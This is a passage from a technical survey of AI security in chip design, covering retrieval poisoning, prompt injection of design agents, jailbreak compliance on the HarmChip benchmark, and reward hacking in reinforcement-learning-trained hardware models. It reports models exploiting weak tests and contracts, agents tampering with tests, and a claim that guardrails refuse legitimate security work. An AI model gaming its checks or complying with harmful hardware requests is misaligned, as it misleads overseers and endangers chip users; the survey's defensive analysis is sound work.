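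One security advantage of retrieval over fine-tuning is that the system can report which modules it used for each answer. If a company keeps those records and later finds that a module was malicious, it can look up every design that used the module.

### What poisoned retrieval did in software

For retrieval poisoning to work, the search has to return the poisoned example, and the model has to reproduce its flaw. If *R* is the first event and *F* the second, then

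$$P(\text{success}) = P(R) \times P(F \mid R)$$

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) measured both steps for software in Java and C. They wrote 85 flawed examples, each aimed at one programming task, and added them to a library of 12,053 sound ones, so 0.7% of the total was flawed. The attacker knew roughly what tasks people would request but had no access to the victim's system.

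All 85 examples appeared in the top three results for their tasks, so *P(R)* was effectively 1. Across three language models, 80–93% of attempts produced code with the intended weakness. A defence that retrieves security advice and adds it to the request cut that share to 40–71%.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also covers an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask for. A single poisoned example led CodeLlama to write vulnerable code about 48% of the time when the attacker knew the request. Without that knowledge, the rate was about 36%, even with poisoned examples equal to 20% of the library. Giving the models three examples instead of one improved their code but also produced 6.5% more vulnerabilities.

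The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Lin and colleagues counted any vulnerable program as a success for the attacker, including those that would have been vulnerable without the poisoned example. Such programs may be common, since Gadey and colleagues cite earlier work in which 62% of C programs generated without any retrieved examples were vulnerable. Gadey and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only programs that contained the particular weakness the attacker had chosen.

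This evidence applies to Verilog only by analogy, but the first step would probably work just as well there. Chip designers keep asking for the same standard blocks, such as buffers, serial ports and arbiters, so an attacker can guess many requests in advance. One module is also only 0.005% of a library the size of DeepV's.

The second step is less certain. Many software vulnerabilities are omissions, such as a missing check on an input, and a model can reproduce an omission without detecting it. A hardware Trojan is usually extra logic that the request doesn't call for, so a capable model may leave it out. A poor design choice, such as the slow adder in Mankali and colleagues' backdoor study, would be easier to pass on because it looks like a normal way to build the circuit.

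### The missing tests on chip-design agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested prompt injection or retrieval poisoning directly on an agent that designs chips. Liu and colleagues leave the security of exchanges between agents, tools and companies as an open question.

A useful test would give an agent the same tasks with clean and with tampered material, then count the designs that contain the attacker's change and still pass verification. The software studies evaluated only the generated code, whereas a design agent also simulates and revises its work. That process might remove a crude flaw by accident, but a Trojan with a rare trigger would probably survive it.

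### Misuse by an authorised user

Separating commands from content can't help when an engineer asks an AI assistant for a Trojan, because the malicious request comes from the person whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. The assistant has to recognise that the request is harmful.

*HarmChip*, published in April 2026, tested 16 language models on 120 threats in 16 areas of hardware security. It concluded that safety guardrails refuse legitimate security work yet often accept harmful requests worded as ordinary engineering. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the first, because the paper doesn't report how often the models refused legitimate requests.

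Compliance with harmful requests varied widely between models. The benchmark has two sets of 360 requests, labelled easy and hard. On the hard set, the four most resistant models complied less than 10% of the time, while Mistral's Devstral complied every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 12.5% of the hard requests and 44% of the easy ones. GPT-4.1 complied with nearly every request, but the newer GPT-5.4 was among the more resistant models. These figures contradict Knechtel and colleagues' summary of the benchmark, which says that even safety-hardened models have almost no resistance.

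The labels "easy" and "hard" are difficult to interpret. According to the paper, a request went into the hard set if the three least susceptible of six trial models complied with it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least susceptible of the six, then complied with fewer than 10% of the hard requests.

The scores also don't measure whether a model still helps with legitimate security work, or whether the code it writes works. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request that mentions security, which would make it useless to engineers who look for Trojans. In one published example, Step-3.5-Flash, one of the two most resistant models, returned an empty reply. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers by reading them. Nobody compiled or simulated the code, so some of the "successful" answers may not work.

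According to NYU Tandon's *AI tools can help hackers plant hidden flaws in computer chips*, the novices in the student competition studied in *Lowering the Bar* included two undergraduate teams whose AI-assisted vulnerabilities were of medium to high severity.

Refusals offer a company limited protection against its own staff, because a rogue designer can switch to a more compliant model, and several are free to download. A record of who requested each change and a review by a second engineer apply whichever tool the designer used.

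### Controlling what comes in

A source allow-list restricts an agent to approved libraries, manuals and suppliers. It removes the easiest ways to attack by keeping out anonymous web pages and newly created GitHub accounts. Venkatesan reports that EDA vendors keep their AI modules self-contained to make the output more predictable, which should have a similar effect. The remaining danger is a malicious contribution to an approved source. A list that approves all of GitHub offers almost no protection, while one that approves only the company's past projects protects well but may leave out the example an engineer needs.

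Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside programs and data. The programs that provide the tools are called MCP servers. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) points out that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, because public registries list tens of thousands of servers written by independent parties. The agent reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so an attacker can hide instructions there too.

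Digital signatures show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Versioning records which release the company approved, so a library or tool description can't change unnoticed afterwards. These measures would catch an attacker who swaps a file on a server or publishes a fake tool under a familiar name. Hashmat and colleagues trace paths from a compromised toolchain to a tampered design at seven stages, from high-level synthesis to sign-off, so the signatures need to cover ordinary design tools as well as the agent's own.

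A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concedes that authenticating MCP servers stops impersonation but not a malicious developer. The xz-utils backdoor reached users in official releases signed by the contributor who had planted it. Pinning a version is also risky, because a company that never updates keeps the old version's security holes.

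### Separating content from commands

The simplest form of separation is to label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. This reduces accidents, but the model still processes everything as one sequence and may follow those instructions despite the label.

A stronger approach is to give the agent less free text. For example, a program can extract the delay of each path from a timing analysis and pass only those numbers to the agent. A field that accepts only a number cannot contain an instruction. Liu and colleagues propose that EDA tools return results in a typed format like this, with standard units and error categories. They want this mainly because tools from different vendors report results in incompatible ways, but it would also block some prompt injection.

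An agent can't implement a specification or repair a module without reading it. A program could strip the comments from outside code first, but this would remove explanations that may help the model. A company could also split the work between two models. One would read outside documents but have no access to tools, and the other would run tools but see only a fixed form filled in by the first. An injected instruction might still make the first model fill in the form wrongly, but it couldn't start a program directly.

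None of this stops retrieval poisoning. A flawed example contains no command to separate out, and the model is supposed to learn from it.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, instead of all the access its user has. An agent fixing a bug in the password counter, for example, needs to read the specification, run the simulator and edit the counter's RTL. It doesn't need to edit the testbench, the assertions, the timing constraints or its own instruction file. If those files are read-only, a hijacked agent could still damage the counter but couldn't weaken the tests that might expose the damage. The attack NVIDIA demonstrated on Codex relied on a malicious library writing an instruction file, so denying the library that permission would have blocked it.

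Companies often want a person to approve risky actions as well. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them all without proper review. It makes sense to require approval only for a few important steps, such as changing an assertion or merging RTL into the main design.

A sandbox limits a running program from outside, so the limits still apply if the model has followed an injected instruction. The software developer Willison (2026) relays advice to run unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. A chip-design agent is harder to isolate completely, because commercial EDA tools usually contact a licence server and need the factory's confidential design data.

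*AgentBound* (2025) combines the two ideas for MCP servers. A manifest lists what each server may access, and a sandbox blocks everything else. In tests on real malicious servers, this prevented behaviour such as data theft. It added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup, which is negligible for an agent that may wait hours for a simulation.

The sandbox doesn't check a tool's output. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) notes that this output may go back into the model's input, which creates a second boundary to defend. A tool with no access to the network or forbidden files could still return a false simulation result or an injected instruction.

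Zang and colleagues recommend running an agent's scripts in a sandbox with regular checkpoints, so that engineers can restore an earlier state. This works well for deleted files and broken layouts. It doesn't help against a Trojan, because engineers have to notice a problem before they restore a checkpoint, and a Trojan produces no visible sign of one.

### Deterministic checks on scripts

Most EDA tools run scripts written in Tcl, a language that can also delete files and start other programs. In *AutoEDA* (2025), the model only chooses values for these scripts, such as how densely to pack the gates, and a conventional program checks the values and inserts them into fixed templates. An injected instruction therefore can't add a command that the templates don't contain, as long as the program also rejects text that Tcl could interpret as code.

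*AutoEDA* was designed for reliability. It changes out-of-range values to the nearest valid ones and resolves conflicting settings automatically, which keeps the flow running after an honest mistake but may hide a sign of tampering. A more cautious version would stop and report the model's original settings. Harmful choices within the valid range would still get through, such as a legal setting that makes the chip slower.

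Rule files need a different check, because a file can run without errors and still omit a rule. Engineers can test a rule file on small layouts with known violations, much as Basu and colleagues suggested testing a model checker with a planted flaw. Liu and colleagues describe such a test of DRC-Coder, which uses language models to write design-rule checks. On one set of rules for standard cells, its checks found every violation and raised no false alarms. The test covers only the rules that somebody has prepared a violation for, so the layouts should come from the factory or another source that the agent can't edit.

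## Reinforcement-learning agents and the rewards they are given

A design agent can produce a harmful circuit even when nobody has tampered with anything it reads. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever scores well, and in chip design the score usually comes from tests and from measurements of speed, size and power. If a security property doesn't affect any of these, training does nothing to preserve it.

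### State, action, policy and reward

The state *s* is the situation the system must act in, and an action *a* is one of the choices available. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in that state. The reward *r* is the score the system receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* to train CodeV-R1, one of the models that Rezakhani and colleagues later poisoned. The state is the specification plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward is 1 if the answer has the right format and its Verilog matches a reference design in simulation, and 0 otherwise.

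For an agent that places blocks on a chip, the state is the partly filled layout, and each action puts the next block somewhere. A simple reward for the finished layout would be

$$r = -(\alpha W + \beta D + \gamma A)$$

where *W* is the total wire length, *D* the delay of the slowest path and *A* the area. Engineers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*.

When training language models, developers often sample a group of answers to the same request and compare their rewards. GRPO, a common method of this kind, gives answer *i* the weight

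$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers pass, those two get a weight of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the rest less likely. Two answers with the same reward get the same weight, however much they differ in other ways. Because of the division, a tiny difference in reward counts as much as a large one when it is the only difference among the rewards.

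### Two layouts with the same score

Suppose a chip has two copies of the password counter, P1 and P2. Wires connect an input block, I, to each copy, and each copy to a comparator, C, which raises an alarm if the copies disagree. An attacker who corrupts one copy with a laser pulse would set off the alarm. The agent has to place these four equal-sized blocks in a row.

| Order | Total wire length | Longest wire | Area | Distance between the copies |
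|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, P1, P2, C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| P1, I, C, P2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If delay is estimated by the longest wire, the two layouts earn the same reward, and no other order earns a higher one. But in the first layout, a pulse that also reaches the neighbouring block could corrupt both copies in the same way without triggering the alarm. If that layout also used slightly less wire, training would favour it.

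Adding the distance between the copies to the reward would help, but the agent could still place them closer together to shorten the wires. A fixed minimum distance would prevent this if an engineer thought to set one.

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) found a similar gap in a test of finished models. One task asked an agent to cut a filter's area by at least 30%. Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by 45% and also reduced power, but the slowest path lost 1.555 nanoseconds of timing margin. The task scored only area, so the result counted as a success.

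Combining area, delay and power into one number doesn't solve the problem. A circuit with a tenth of the area but twice the delay and twice the power has a geometric-mean improvement of $\sqrt[3]{10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 1.36$, so it scores better than the original. *ARES* (2026) points out that some agents don't count power at all. The system in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) uses separate conditions instead of a single score. It accepts a change only if an equivalence check passes, power falls, the circuit meets timing and its area is at most 10% above the original's.

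### When a wrong design scores better than a right one

Zhu and colleagues test most clocked circuits with random inputs for a total of 100,000 cycles. If part of a circuit matters only when 24 input bits take one particular combination, the tests have about a 0.6% chance of exercising it. A model could leave that part out and almost always get the full reward of 1, but it would gain nothing, because a correct design gets the same reward.

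Evidence from software suggests that flaws in the reward matter. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, basing rewards on either the original tests (about three per task) or roughly a hundred extra ones. About half of the answers that the weak tests wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. But such answers didn't become more common over 400 training steps, and the two versions of the main model ended 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found more harm on access-control rules, where training on one lenient score lowered true performance in every replication run.

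Rewarding small area changes the incentive, because leaving logic out makes a circuit smaller. *ChipSeek* (2025) therefore rewards low power, delay and area only after a design has passed every functional test. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, also require a pass first, but then push much harder. Their system trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a single circuit while it searches for a better version of that circuit. With *M* as the product of area, delay and power, the reward is

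$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{syntax}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{tests}} + 10\,\frac{M_{\text{ref}}}{M}$$

Passing the tests earns 1 point, and halving *M* from the reference value adds 10. On the RTLLM benchmark, the system cut *M* by 65% on average, compared with 26% for the best earlier system.

Those results depend on RTLLM's testbenches, which Bhadra graded by mutation testing. Of 46 testbenches, 33 caught fewer than 95% of the planted bugs, and three caught none. Those three were for an edge detector, a square-wave generator and an 8-bit adder, whose testbench missed an inverted sum.

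These three circuits are all among the eight that Zhou and colleagues improved most, with cuts in *M* of 98.6%, 91.4% and 89.2%. The earlier systems in their comparison cut *M* by at most 10% on any of the three. If improvement size were unrelated to test quality, all three would land in the top eight only about once in 300 times. It is also hard to see how a working 8-bit adder could improve on an ordinary one by a factor of 70.

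The model may therefore have removed logic that the tests didn't check. Alternatively, the timing tool may be responsible, because Zhou and colleagues report that it gives a delay of zero for a few designs, which distorts *M*. Checking whether the three circuits are equivalent to the reference designs would settle the question.

They also worked on a floating-point component from the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor, and cut its area times delay by 59%. The new version matched the old one on about 1,050 test inputs, which they describe as functional equivalence. But the component takes two 24-bit numbers and a mode bit, so it has $2^{49}$ possible inputs. It has no clock or memory, so a formal proof of equivalence should be quick.

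*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a confirmed fault in a hardware reward. The scoring program treated the absence of an error message as a pass, so it rewarded simulations that stopped before finishing their checks. The developers changed the program to require an explicit pass message. They don't report that the model had learned to stop simulations early. The model did learn to cheat when trained to write code for graphics processors. Some of its answers called an existing library to do the calculation instead of implementing it.

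### Formal proof as the reward

A formal proof covers every input, but a model can still exploit a weak statement of what it has to prove. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a contract, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. The model received a reward of 1 for a program proven to meet its contract, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for one that altered the contract or turned off verification.

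The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which means that the verifier accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs. Tan looked at some of them. In one task, the contract required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program returned zero for every input, which made it useless even though its proof was valid. In another, the contract contained a function that computed the answer, and the program was correct because it called that function.

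Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from programs that cheated. After Tan removed tasks with weak or revealing contracts and drew on a wider set of problems, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247. The new tasks were also harder, so the drop in reward doesn't measure the amount of cheating.

The same weakness appears when the model writes the contract. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model earned its reward by writing contracts so weak that they passed trivially. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a proven contract 0.5 points, and up to 0.5 more for ruling out wrong outputs. Under this scoring alone, an empty contract would earn 0.5, while a meaningful one whose proof failed would earn only 0.2. They therefore give zero to vacuous contracts, and to answers that change the program or add assumptions in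 place of proof.

They also tried leaving out parts of the reward. When the model could earn points for ruling out wrong outputs even if its contract wasn't proven, its contracts ruled out 32% more wrong outputs. But fewer contracts passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning began.

These studies all concern software, but vacuous assertions and contradictory assumptions are hardware equivalents of an empty contract. A model rewarded for each proven assertion would have the same incentive to write them, though this is an inference from the software results.

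*EARL* (2025) gives the highest reward to Verilog that an equivalence tool matches to a reference design. A complete reference leaves far less room for cheating than a loose contract. But near misses earn almost full credit, so some wrong circuits still score well. If the reference has a flaw, the model has to reproduce it to get the top reward.

### Tampering with the reward

In all these cases, the people who set the reward were honest. An attacker could change the reward by tampering with the scoring program, the tools that supply its measurements or the reference designs. Restoring the original reward afterwards wouldn't undo what the model had already learned.

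CodeV-R1's reference designs came from GitHub. If one of them leaked a key through an ordinary output, the model would be rewarded for reproducing the leak. The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the data offers some protection. They had one model describe each design in words and another write new Verilog from the description, then dropped the example if the two circuits behaved differently in simulation. This should remove a leak that the description omits, but not one described as a normal feature. A Trojan with a rare trigger would probably get through because the simulation is unlikely to activate it, but for the same reason the reward wouldn't teach the model to copy it.

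An attacker could also corrupt the measurements. Zhou and colleagues get their area figures from Yosys, which Hashmat and colleagues attacked through its software libraries. A tampered copy could report false areas and steer the search towards circuits the attacker prefers.

None of these reinforcement-learning studies tested such an attack. Research on reinforcement learning in hardware security has looked at other uses. *Reinforcement Learning for Hardware Security* (2022), for example, is about finding Trojans. In chip design, researchers have demonstrated a faulty reward and a loss of speed that was not scored, but deliberate tampering with the reward remains an inference.

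Developers can stop an agent from interfering with its own score. Bhadra disqualifies any agent that edits the tests, the timing constraints or the original design. A separate rule was supposed to keep agents from reading the tests, but Bhadra later found that the software hadn't enforced it during the reported runs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes software agents that tampered with tests or looked up the answers. Better training tasks and monitoring of each step cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%. Such monitoring wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the reward, because the agent could earn the tampered reward through ordinary-looking work.

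### Attacks on learned layout checkers

Some layout checks also rely on machine learning, and researchers have attacked these directly. The classic example is the work on lithographic hotspots by Liu, Tan and colleagues, from about 2020. In their poisoning study, a certain shape in the layout triggered the backdoor in the hotspot detector.

In a companion study, the attacker left the detector intact and changed the layout. Changing an average of 0.5% of the area made the detector miss a hotspot in up to 99.7% of cases. The altered layouts still met the design constraints, so design-rule checking would not have flagged them. Training the detector on altered layouts made it about three times as robust. The group later countered the poisoning attack by adding varied copies of the training examples, which cut the attack's success rate from 84% to about zero without anyone having to find the poisoned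 examples.

A missed hotspot mainly threatens yield, the share of chips that work. A badly printed wire usually makes a chip differ from its netlist, so factory tests have a good chance of catching it, but by then the company has paid for the wafers. Lithography simulation is slower than the learned detector but doesn't depend on it, and could find the problem before manufacture.

A learned checker is a bigger risk when it supplies the reward. *VERIRL* (2025) trains a model on simulation pass rates to score Verilog, because simulation alone gives too little feedback. Training rewards the agent for higher scores, so it may learn to write flawed code that the model scores highly, even without an attacker.

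### What the later checks catch

Later stages of the design flow catch many of the designs that simulation wrongly rewards. *CktFormalizer* (2026) ran these stages on designs by an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol. On ResBench, only 57% of the designs that passed RTL simulation got through synthesis and layout. On RTLLM, 97% did, but only about 80% still worked when the researchers simulated the resulting gates.

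*Clock-Gating Insertion Strategies on an Open-Source MSP430 Core* (2026) gives a narrower example. Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to idle parts of a circuit. Versions with gating written into the RTL passed all ten tests in RTL simulation but failed in netlist simulation. The version in which the synthesis tool added the gating passed in both simulations.

Comparing the netlist with the RTL would also be worthwhile for Zhou and colleagues' C910 component. The published code reads signals inside smaller blocks directly instead of through the blocks' outputs. Simulators accept this, but synthesis tools may treat it differently, so the circuit that Yosys measured may not be the one that passed the tests.

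Equivalence checking is especially useful when an agent improves an existing design, because the company already has a reference. If the agent removes logic that affects an output, a complete proof of equivalence will fail, even if that logic matters only under rare conditions. Simulation is a weaker substitute. The functional check in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) compares outputs on a representative set of inputs, and for some designs it accepts results that arrive up to 16 cycles late.

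Even a complete equivalence proof can't protect the two password counters, because in a circuit without faults the copies always agree and the alarm never goes off. An agent could delete one copy, fix the alarm at "off" and save almost half the area without changing any output. The design would still pass the equivalence, layout and timing checks, but the chip would have no protection against the laser.

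Some encryption circuits do extra work so that their power use reveals less about the key, and an agent rewarded for saving power has a reason to remove the logic that does this. Clock gating, which also saves power, can make power use depend more on the data. Engineers can tell synthesis tools to leave protective logic alone, but an agent that edits the RTL acts before synthesis, so engineers would also have to lock those parts of the RTL and confirm that the logic is still in the netlist.

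## AI tools that search designs for Trojans and security bugs

Most of the checks described so far compare a circuit with a reference, such as a specification, an assertion or an earlier version. Other tools examine the circuit on its own and estimate whether it contains a Trojan. Early ones such as FANCI followed hand-written rules, and later Trojans got past them. Newer tools learn from examples of clean and tampered circuits, or use language models to search for Trojans.

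### Classifying a circuit as a graph

GNN4TJ, from 2021, uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from networks of connected items. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an extended version. The software first merges a design's Verilog files and converts them into a data-flow graph. Each node is a signal, a constant or an operation, and each link shows that one value depends on another. In the password counter, the next count depends on an adder, which depends on the current count and the constant 1. A Trojan that stops the count would add nodes, including a comparison and a branch.

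Each node starts with a list of numbers that records its type. The model then updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours:

$$X^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2} X^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of *X* holds one node's numbers. *A* records which nodes are linked, counting each node as linked to itself, and *D* adjusts for how many links a node has. *W* contains weights learned in training, and *σ* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. GNN4TJ applies this step twice for RTL, so each node's final numbers depend on every node within two links of it.

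Next, the model scores the nodes and keeps the highest-scoring 80%. It takes the largest value in each position across the remaining nodes to produce a single list of numbers for the whole circuit. A small neural network converts that list into a probability that the circuit contains a Trojan.

Judging such a detector requires both recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of Trojans it flags, and precision, which is the share of its alarms that are real. When Yasaei and colleagues left out the step that discards low-scoring nodes, one version of the detector labelled every test design based on the DES encryption circuit as infected, which gave it perfect recall but only 50% precision.

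Yasaei and colleagues' full detector found 97% of infected RTL designs, taking about 21 milliseconds per design, and 84% of infected netlists. They started with 34 Trojans in three host circuits from the Trust-Hub collection and expanded them to 132 RTL samples, 85 of them infected. For each test, they held back every version of one host circuit and trained on the rest.

This is stricter than mixing all the samples at random, but the training and test sets may still have shared some Trojans. The team had enlarged the collection by copying some Trust-Hub Trojans into two other encryption circuits, so the same Trojan could appear in one circuit during training and in another during the test.

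### Locating suspicious lines

GNN4TJ classifies each circuit as a whole, so an engineer still has to find the Trojan. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) describes a tool that flags specific gates, with a separate structural rule for each known group of Trojans. Such rules are easy to understand but offer little protection against a new group.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, use a language model to find suspicious lines of RTL. TrojanLoC takes each token's embedding, the list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, from a model fine-tuned on Verilog. The model doesn't write anything, and the software averages the embeddings:

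$$z = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of token *k*, and *t* is the number of tokens. The software calculates one average for the whole module and one for each line. A small neural network compresses the averages to 128 numbers. For each line, the software joins these numbers to those of the neighbouring lines and passes them to a classifier built from many small decision trees. The classifier predicts whether the line belongs to a Trojan.

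The results use the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

TrojanLoC detected infected modules with an F1 of 0.98–0.99. Its F1 for individual Trojan lines was about 0.81 when the classifier saw each line alone, and 0.87–0.89 when it also saw one line on either side. The extra lines probably help because a trigger's condition and its payload are often close together.

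The module scores look better than they are because about 80% of the modules contained a Trojan. Xiao, Wang and colleagues took about 4,000 clean designs and used GPT-4.1 to make four infected copies of each, one for each type of Trojan. A detector that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. TrojanSAINT, a graph-based detector in the same comparison, had an F1 of 0.88. TrojanLoC did clearly better, but its published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 4% of clean modules.

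GPT-4.1 also wrote all the Trojans and none of the clean designs, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's coding style. The team removed comments and variable names that revealed the Trojans, but a model's style also shows in how it arranges code. One way to test for this would be to have GPT-4.1 make harmless edits to the clean designs and count how many the detector flags.

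A similar problem affects the claim that Trojan lines consistently rank among the most suspicious 3–5%, which would save engineers a lot of reading. The line-level F1 scores of 0.96 for clean lines and 0.89 for Trojan lines are only possible together if about a quarter of all lines belong to Trojans, so the top 5% can contain at most about a fifth of the Trojan lines. One correctly flagged line may still be enough to lead an engineer to the rest. But a real Trojan would be much harder to find, because it might take up only ten lines in a hundred thousand.

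### Generating inputs that activate rare logic

An older line of research tries to set the Trojan off. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a factory adds the Trojan, so the designers still have a clean netlist, and that the attacker builds the trigger from rare nets, which are wires that seldom take one of their two values. A circuit with 150 rare nets has about 20 million possible four-net triggers. Testing each one separately would take too long, but a single input can set many rare nets to their rare values at once.

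DETERRENT trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find large groups of rare nets that one input can activate together. The state $s_t$ is the group so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next net to add. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} |s_t \cup \{a_t\}|^2 & \text{if one input can activate the whole group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is the square of the group's size, so adding a fifth compatible net to a group of four earns 25 points. This encourages the agent to keep searching as compatible nets become harder to find. After training, the software picks the largest distinct groups and uses a SAT solver to find an input that activates each one.

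To test DETERRENT, Gohil and colleagues inserted 100 random Trojans, each with a four-net trigger, into each test circuit. On four small circuits, DETERRENT's inputs activated an average of 95.75% of the triggers, compared with 27.75% for random inputs and 10% for a commercial test generator. On a simple MIPS processor, DETERRENT activated 97 of the 100 triggers with 1,304 inputs, while 25,000 random inputs activated none.

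The paper's headline saving, an average of 169 times fewer inputs than earlier methods, is less representative. Two of the seven circuits had savings of more than 500 times, and the other five had savings of between 1 and 5 times. The total number of inputs across all seven fell by about 47%.

DETERRENT was not designed for Trojans written into RTL by a backdoored model or a dishonest supplier. In those cases, the company may have no clean netlist to generate the test inputs or calculate the correct outputs from. The test Trojans were also based on the same assumption about rare nets as the search, so the results don't show how well DETERRENT would find a trigger built another way.

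### A supervisor and six specialists

Other tools look for security bugs whether or not anyone planted them. In *MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor agent reads a chip's documentation, works out what each block must protect, and assigns the checks to six specialist agents.

| Specialist | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Linter | Picks relevant rules from a commercial lint tool's 1,255 and runs them |
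| Assertion | Writes assertions and checks them with a formal tool |
| CWE | Compares the code with Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of known weaknesses |
| Similar bug | Looks for lines that resemble a bug already found |
| Anomaly | Groups similar assignments and examines those that fit no group |
| Simulator | Runs the block's existing tests and reads the logs of any that fail |

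The supervisor can call the specialists in any order, read the code itself and request a second check before it writes a report. In one example, it calls the linter to check a state machine, the part of a circuit that steps through a fixed set of states. The linter chooses the relevant rules, runs the lint tool and finds a state that the circuit can never enter.

Collini and colleagues tested MARVEL on 12 blocks of an OpenTitan chip into which the organisers of a hacking competition had inserted vulnerabilities. MARVEL reported 48 issues, 20 of which were real security vulnerabilities. It gave the correct line of code for 11 of the 20, the wrong line for five and no line for four. Analysing a block took at most 23 minutes, and each run cost up to $2.

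Most of the 28 false reports described problems that language models had hallucinated. Others described questionable coding style that posed no security risk. The linter agent contributed to two correct reports and nine false ones, and the CWE agent to ten correct and 14 false. A precision of 42% is useful for a tool this cheap, because an engineer can review 48 reports in a reasonable time. But precision doesn't measure the share of the planted bugs that MARVEL found. It missed an undriven output, which the linter or CWE agent could easily have caught if the supervisor had run either on that file.

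Some systems split the work between a language model and conventional tools. Knechtel and colleagues describe LASHED, in which a conventional analysis tool flags possible violations and a language model filters out the false ones. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), GPT-4o lists possible bugs and writes a property for each that simulation or formal tools can check.

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the RTL and firmware of roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software as it starts. This code often repeats a check on purpose so that an attacker can't bypass it by disturbing a single bit, and an AI model without that context may report the repetition as a mistake. Each bug-hunting agent therefore receives a short threat model and a summary of the project's deliberate safeguards.

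One agent audits each file, a second merges duplicate findings, and a reviewer rejects findings that the code doesn't support. Another agent then writes a test that demonstrates the flaw. The system marks a finding as unverified if that agent changed the production code to make the test work.

The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. The number of distinct bugs may be lower, since a bug found in more than one run could be counted again. Five of the six targets were firmware, so there is less evidence on RTL. Of 34 known firmware bugs, the system found 17 with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Flash, the auditors found 18, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight.

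Human reviewers also disagreed with each other: on the 56 findings that more than one maintainer labelled, their labels matched only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One reviewer cared more about whether a flaw was exploitable by itself, and another about whether a required safeguard was missing.

MJOLNIR looks for unintentional bugs. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments. Somebody who planted a Trojan might include such instructions, so the confirmed bugs are little evidence of how well the system would find Trojans.

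### Why most Trojan alarms would be false

Trojans are presumably much rarer than bugs, so even an accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose one module in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious modules and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million modules, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

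In general, if *p* is the share of modules that are malicious, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one real alarm but would not remove any of the 9,999 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 99%.

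| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

At TrojanLoC's rate of roughly 4%, about one alarm in 400 would be real. If an engineer needed an hour to dismiss each false alarm, the 9,999 in the original example would take about five years of full-time work.

Nobody knows the true share of malicious modules, and one in 10,000 may be far too high. The share would also differ between suppliers. A company that already suspects a contractor can reasonably assume a higher share for that contractor's blocks, which makes an alarm on one of them more likely to be correct.

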